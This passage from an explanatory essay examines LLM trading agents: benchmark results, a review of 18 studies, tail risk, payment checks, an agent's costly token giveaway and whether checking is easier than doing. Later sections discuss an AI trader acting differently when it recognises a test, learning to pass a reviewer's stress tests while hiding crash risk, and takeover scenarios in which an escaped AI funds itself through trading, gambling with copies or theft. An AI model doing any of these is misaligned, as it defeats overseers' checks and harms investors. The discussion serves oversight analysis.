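| Six AI models, range of average returns | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| Fund that tracks the S&P 500 | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

The agents beat the index in 2022 because they kept more than half of their money in cash. Wang removed the effects of the market and common investing styles, such as holding recent winners, and found no statistically significant excess return in any of the 91 runs. The excess return averaged −2.3 percent a year.

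Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average. The AI agents ranked at the 54th, so their trades were about as good as random picks.

Even a clean backtest is weak evidence of a single agent's skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random numbers ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The standard error of a run's yearly excess return was typically about 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, an agent that really beat the market by 5 percent a year would need about eight years of returns to show it, even without allowing for a crash absent from the data.

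The six models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, and none had private information or tools. A stronger system might do better, but its owner would have the same difficulty proving it.

### What 18 studies reported

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 18 studies of such agents gave enough evidence for their claims. It looked for six possible problems: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs, picking the best of many versions, and testing in only one kind of market.

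None of the studies fully dealt with any of the first five. The question about memory applied to 16 studies, and 11 of them reported nothing about it. FinMem chose its trading system's risk setting by looking at which one earned the most in the test itself. When other researchers reproduced TradingAgents, another trading system, its Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs.

On the sixth problem, the review's text counts four studies with results from more than one kind of market, but its table shows six. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight tested their agents for less than a year at a stretch. Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies by hand, so these counts don't measure how common the problems are across the field. A badly reported result may also still be correct.

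Amateur traders often judge their agents over weeks. A May 2026 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, described Jake Nesler, an engineer whose agent gained about 7 percent in 30 days while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5 percent. During that time, the agent's portfolio fell by as much as 22 percent from a peak. The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and Nesler had to push it towards riskier trades.

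He also let an agent bet on the price of Bitcoin. It won about 60 percent of its bets but eventually lost everything. A trader who wins 60 percent of the time still loses money if the average loss is more than 1.5 times the average gain.

### Has anyone measured the tail risk of AI traders?

The six problems in the review don't include hidden tail risk. Testing in several kinds of market would help only if one of them had a crash of the kind that exposes the risk. Wang measures the worst 5 percent of daily returns, but mostly in accounts that own ordinary shares without borrowing, where large losses are hard to hide.

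The closest test is *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which eight language models traded options using market data from 2025. In one task they traded around companies' earnings announcements, and in another they traded options that expired the same day. Across both tasks, the models had 38 unusually large gains and only 5 unusually large losses, but every model's median result was a loss in each task.

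The models mostly bought options, losing a small premium most of the time and occasionally winning a lot, which is the reverse of hidden tail risk. The result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the large losses that happened in one year. None of these studies calculated what the agents' positions would lose in a crash that wasn't in the data.

Some AI traders could take such risks. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 options-trading agents and broker interfaces. Thirteen could reach a position with no limit on its losses, and 17 could trade without a person approving the order. These counts don't measure how often either happens.

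### What a user can confirm about an agent's payments

A bank's record shows whether a payment went through, but the agent may have misunderstood the user's request before paying. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, deals with this by having the user sign a digital record of the request. If the user is present, they sign the exact purchase and price; otherwise, they can sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price. Anyone with both records can then compare the payment with what the user signed.

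Brokers offer checks on trading agents. The comparison site Finder reviewed five platforms in an article that K99.1FM carried as *What happens to your money* (2026). Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade, and its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. At Public, the customer must approve each agent before it starts. SoFi's tool lets customers set the rules and test them on past prices.

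Customers can therefore find out what the agent did, and sometimes whether it followed instructions, but not whether the trades were wise. According to Finder, all five platforms leave the risk of bad trades with the customer. SIPC, the American scheme that protects brokerage accounts, covers up to $500,000 of assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades.

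The best-known mistake by an AI agent making payments happened on 22 February 2026. Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 and an account on the social network X. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5 percent of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who asked for money.

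The builder, pashpashpash, explains what went wrong in the blog post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A software error made the agent's session unusable, so he started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent learned from them that it gave away tokens, but not that it already owned 52 million. When somebody asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

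The builder values the gift at about $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000, and the agent's own post, quoted by ForkLog, gives a quarter of a million dollars. The price of a new token can change within minutes, and selling 52 million tokens at once would probably have raised less than any of these amounts. The OECD entry also attributes the gift to a misunderstood request, but by the builder's account the agent understood the request and misread its own balance.

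The blockchain processed this transfer correctly, so waiting for more block confirmations would not have helped. Comparing the intended $300 with the outgoing amount would have caught the mistake, and so would a limit of $1,000 per transfer. A trading agent can also become riskier when it lacks information about its own holdings. When Luo and colleagues removed this information from three models that traded same-day options, the models' largest fall from a peak rose on average from 4.4 to 12.4 percent.

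### Delegating to an AI, and by an AI

An AI system that is weak at finance can safely delegate a payment if it can get the bank's record directly, because checking the payment against that record takes no expertise. The system still needs the correct account number, and it could accept a forged document, as Peregrine's regulator accepted forged confirmations.

The same AI can't pick a skilled trader from a list of past returns, because steady returns may hide the risk of a crash. Greater intelligence would help it ask for better evidence, such as the trader's positions, but wouldn't let it recover information the returns don't contain.

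People who supervise an AI trader have the same difficulty, but they can copy the AI and run it in a simulated crash, which nobody can do with a human fund manager. They could then see whether it keeps buying as the price falls, as Lo's second fund did. They would need to simulate many different crashes, though, and an AI that recognised the test might behave differently with real money.

How an AI learns to trade could also create hidden tail risk. Suppose a developer trains it with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, and sets the reward equal to each month's profit. One strategy, the earlier example, usually gains 1 percent but has a 2 percent chance each month of losing 60 percent. Another safely earns 0.5 percent a month. The risky strategy gets the higher reward in 98 percent of months.

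The developer has only one market history to train on. If that history is calm, replaying it more times doesn't add a crash, and every replay rewards the risky strategy even though it loses money on average. If crashes were as common in training as in reality, the AI would probably learn to avoid the strategy. Otherwise, it could learn to take hidden tail risk without any intention to deceive, and the developer might see only excellent results.

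Adding a penalty for risk may not prevent this. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) proposes the reward

$$R = w_1\,252\mu + w_3\,\frac{252\mu}{\beta} - w_2\,\sigma_{\text{down}} + w_4\,\frac{\mu-\mu_b}{\beta}$$

Here μ is the average daily return, μ_b is the benchmark's, and 252 is the number of trading days in a year. The penalty σ_down measures the variation of losses, β is the strategy's sensitivity to the market, and the w's are weights. A strategy with few losses in the training data incurs almost no penalty. The reward also divides two terms by β. Lo found a β of 0.16 for emerging-market funds in rising markets, which would make those terms about six times as large as a β of 1 would. On calm data, this reward could favour hidden tail risk even more strongly than a reward based only on profit.

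Developers can try to reduce large losses directly if their data contain some. Chen (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained an AI on historical prices to hedge an options dealer's positions and judged it by its average loss in the worst cases. From 2018 to 2023, that average was 3.1 percent smaller than under ordinary delta hedging. Chen warns that the evidence comes from a single market history.

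Training an AI on short-run profit could plausibly lead it to take hidden tail risk, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. *LiveOption* doesn't settle the question because it used general-purpose models without further training. A direct test would train some agents on data with a crash and others on data without one, then stress-test both groups' positions.

### Is checking easier than doing?

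The difficulty of supervising AI traders is part of a wider dispute in AI safety. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. A customer can compare two phones without knowing how to build either, and reviewing a scientific paper takes far less effort than doing the research. If this holds generally, people can supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't do themselves, especially if other AI systems help them evaluate it.

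John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied to this kind of argument in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a class of mathematical problems that computer scientists define as having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

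Finance has examples for both sides. A client can confirm a payment without access to the banking system that made it. It is easy to build a portfolio that can't lose more than 20 percent, by keeping 80 percent in cash and buying ordinary shares with the rest, but it can be very hard to tell whether somebody else's complicated portfolio has the same limit. Judging skill from returns is an even clearer case for Wentworth. Buffett could choose a good investment in a day, while the cautious test needed 34 years of Berkshire's returns to detect his skill.

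Leike's view is more convincing when the checker can decide what form the work takes, as a client does with a trading mandate. Wentworth's objection applies to the good strategies the mandate rules out, and to anyone who accepts complicated work and hopes to evaluate it later.

### Can a client avoid having to judge the trader?

Somebody who can't identify a skilled trader can buy an index fund. An AI that is weak at finance can do the same, because checking the fund requires only its return, the index's return and a custodian's record of the shares. In 2026 all six models in Wang's benchmark earned less on average than a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An index fund can still lose a lot of money in a crash, but the client can see how it is invested. An index fund seems best for most people who just want to invest savings, but it doesn't help a company that needs to hedge a currency or decide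 whether to lend to a customer.

Small stakes limit the damage only if the agent can't lose more than the stake, which isn't true of some of the options agents that Wang and Saxena examined. They are also a poor test of a strategy. Suppose a client gives $10,000 to the strategy with the 2 percent monthly chance of a 60 percent loss, sees no such loss for three years, and is encouraged to invest $1 million. The chance of a 60 percent loss in the next year is still about 21 percent.

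Dividing the money among many agents reduces the risk of a large loss if their losses are independent. With 20 agents running that strategy, there is a 33 percent chance each month that at least one suffers a crash, but each crash costs only 3 percent of the client's money. The client still loses money on average, because dividing the money doesn't change the strategy's expected return.

AI agents are probably less independent than they appear. Xu and colleagues cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that shared models and data could make traders behave alike. Wang's results also suggest this. All five models that traded actively preferred shares with good news, and during the 2020 crash the agents cut their average shareholding from 69 to 14 percent of their money. Twenty copies of one model may therefore behave more like a single trader, and a shock that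 affects them all can go unnoticed until it happens.

AI reviewers that read every position are more promising. Much tail risk stays hidden because nobody does tedious checks, such as comparing the strikes of the puts Structured Alpha held with the strikes it had promised. An AI could check every contract every day, as long as the positions come directly from a custodian. It could also run far more stress tests than a human team.

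A reviewer can read everything and still not understand it. It has to choose which market crashes to test, and it can't tell how a strategy will change unless it can also run the trader. If Arora and his colleagues are right about rigged derivatives, finding some flaws may take more computing power than any reviewer has. A reviewer built on the same model as the trader may also make the same mistakes.

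Letting the trader learn from the reviewer's decisions adds another danger. Prosecutors alleged that Tournant told a colleague to buy just enough cheap puts to pass a stress test. An AI trader rewarded for profit and for passing the review could similarly learn to choose positions that lose money only in crashes the reviewer doesn't test.

People can test a reviewer by hiding known problems in the portfolios it reads. Wang tested the benchmark's own leak check in a similar way, by planting leaks. The check missed three of the four kinds of leak in every 2026 run because it tested days on which the agents made no decisions. Once it tested days with decisions, it caught all 48 leaks. An AI reviewer of financial positions needs the same kind of trial, with hidden puts instead of leaks, before anyone relies on it.

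### Could an AI fund itself by trading?

Some takeover scenarios, in which an AI system escapes human control and gains power, assume that it could pay for its own computers and helpers. In 2023 the evaluation group now called METR listed acquiring resources as one of the abilities an AI would need to survive on its own. Trading looks like an obvious way to earn the money, since an AI can do it online at any hour.

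An AI that trades its own money doesn't have to prove its skill to anybody, but it still needs skill. The general-purpose agents in Wang's benchmark showed none, though a much more capable system might have some. ForkLog reports that Pash set Lobstar Wilde the goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million, though Pash himself says he told it to have fun. Even a system that earned 50 percent a year would need more than seven years to make that twentyfold gain.

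An AI without skill could gamble, and being ruined afterwards might not matter if it needed the money only briefly. If its bets are fair and it can't lose more than it has, its chance of ever turning $50,000 into $1 million is at most 1 in 20, by the same inequality that limits how often an unskilled manager can pass the cautious test. Making copies of itself doesn't get around this, because twenty copies with $50,000 each would start with $1 million between them. If their bets are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches $1 million is at most 64 percent.

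A short horizon matters more when managing other people's money, because an imitator like Foster and Young's Oz, with a $100 million fund, will probably collect about $4.3 million in fees in the first year. A human manager might hold back to protect a reputation and career or to avoid prison, but an AI that needs the money for only one year and doesn't care what happens next would have much less reason to.

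Such an AI would first have to persuade people to hand over $100 million, and most large investors want to see a record and know who they are dealing with. Postponing pay would also work much better against this AI than against an ordinary imitator, who can wait for a bonus held in escrow. A bonus that arrives in ten years is worthless to an AI that needs the money this year. For this to work, the management fee would have to be postponed too. Requiring a deposit up front would stop an AI that starts with no money.

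The same reasoning applies to borrowing. A borrower that doesn't expect to be around when the loan is due will agree to any interest rate, so a higher rate doesn't protect the lender. The lender can protect itself by requiring good collateral, but then the borrower must already own something valuable.

It would therefore be a mistake to assume in a scenario that trading profits will be reliable and grow with the AI's general intelligence. But the AI may not need them, because it could do paid work that customers can check on delivery, such as writing software, or it could steal. The thieves who took $1.5 billion from Bybit needed no investment skill, and they benefited from final settlement because the transfers could not be reversed. A scenario that requires a single large sum is much harder to rule out than one that requires years of steady returns.

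However the AI got the money, it would have to spend it, and anyone who sells it computing power can easily confirm that a payment has arrived. But the payment record doesn't show what the customer wants the computers for, or whether there is a person behind the account.
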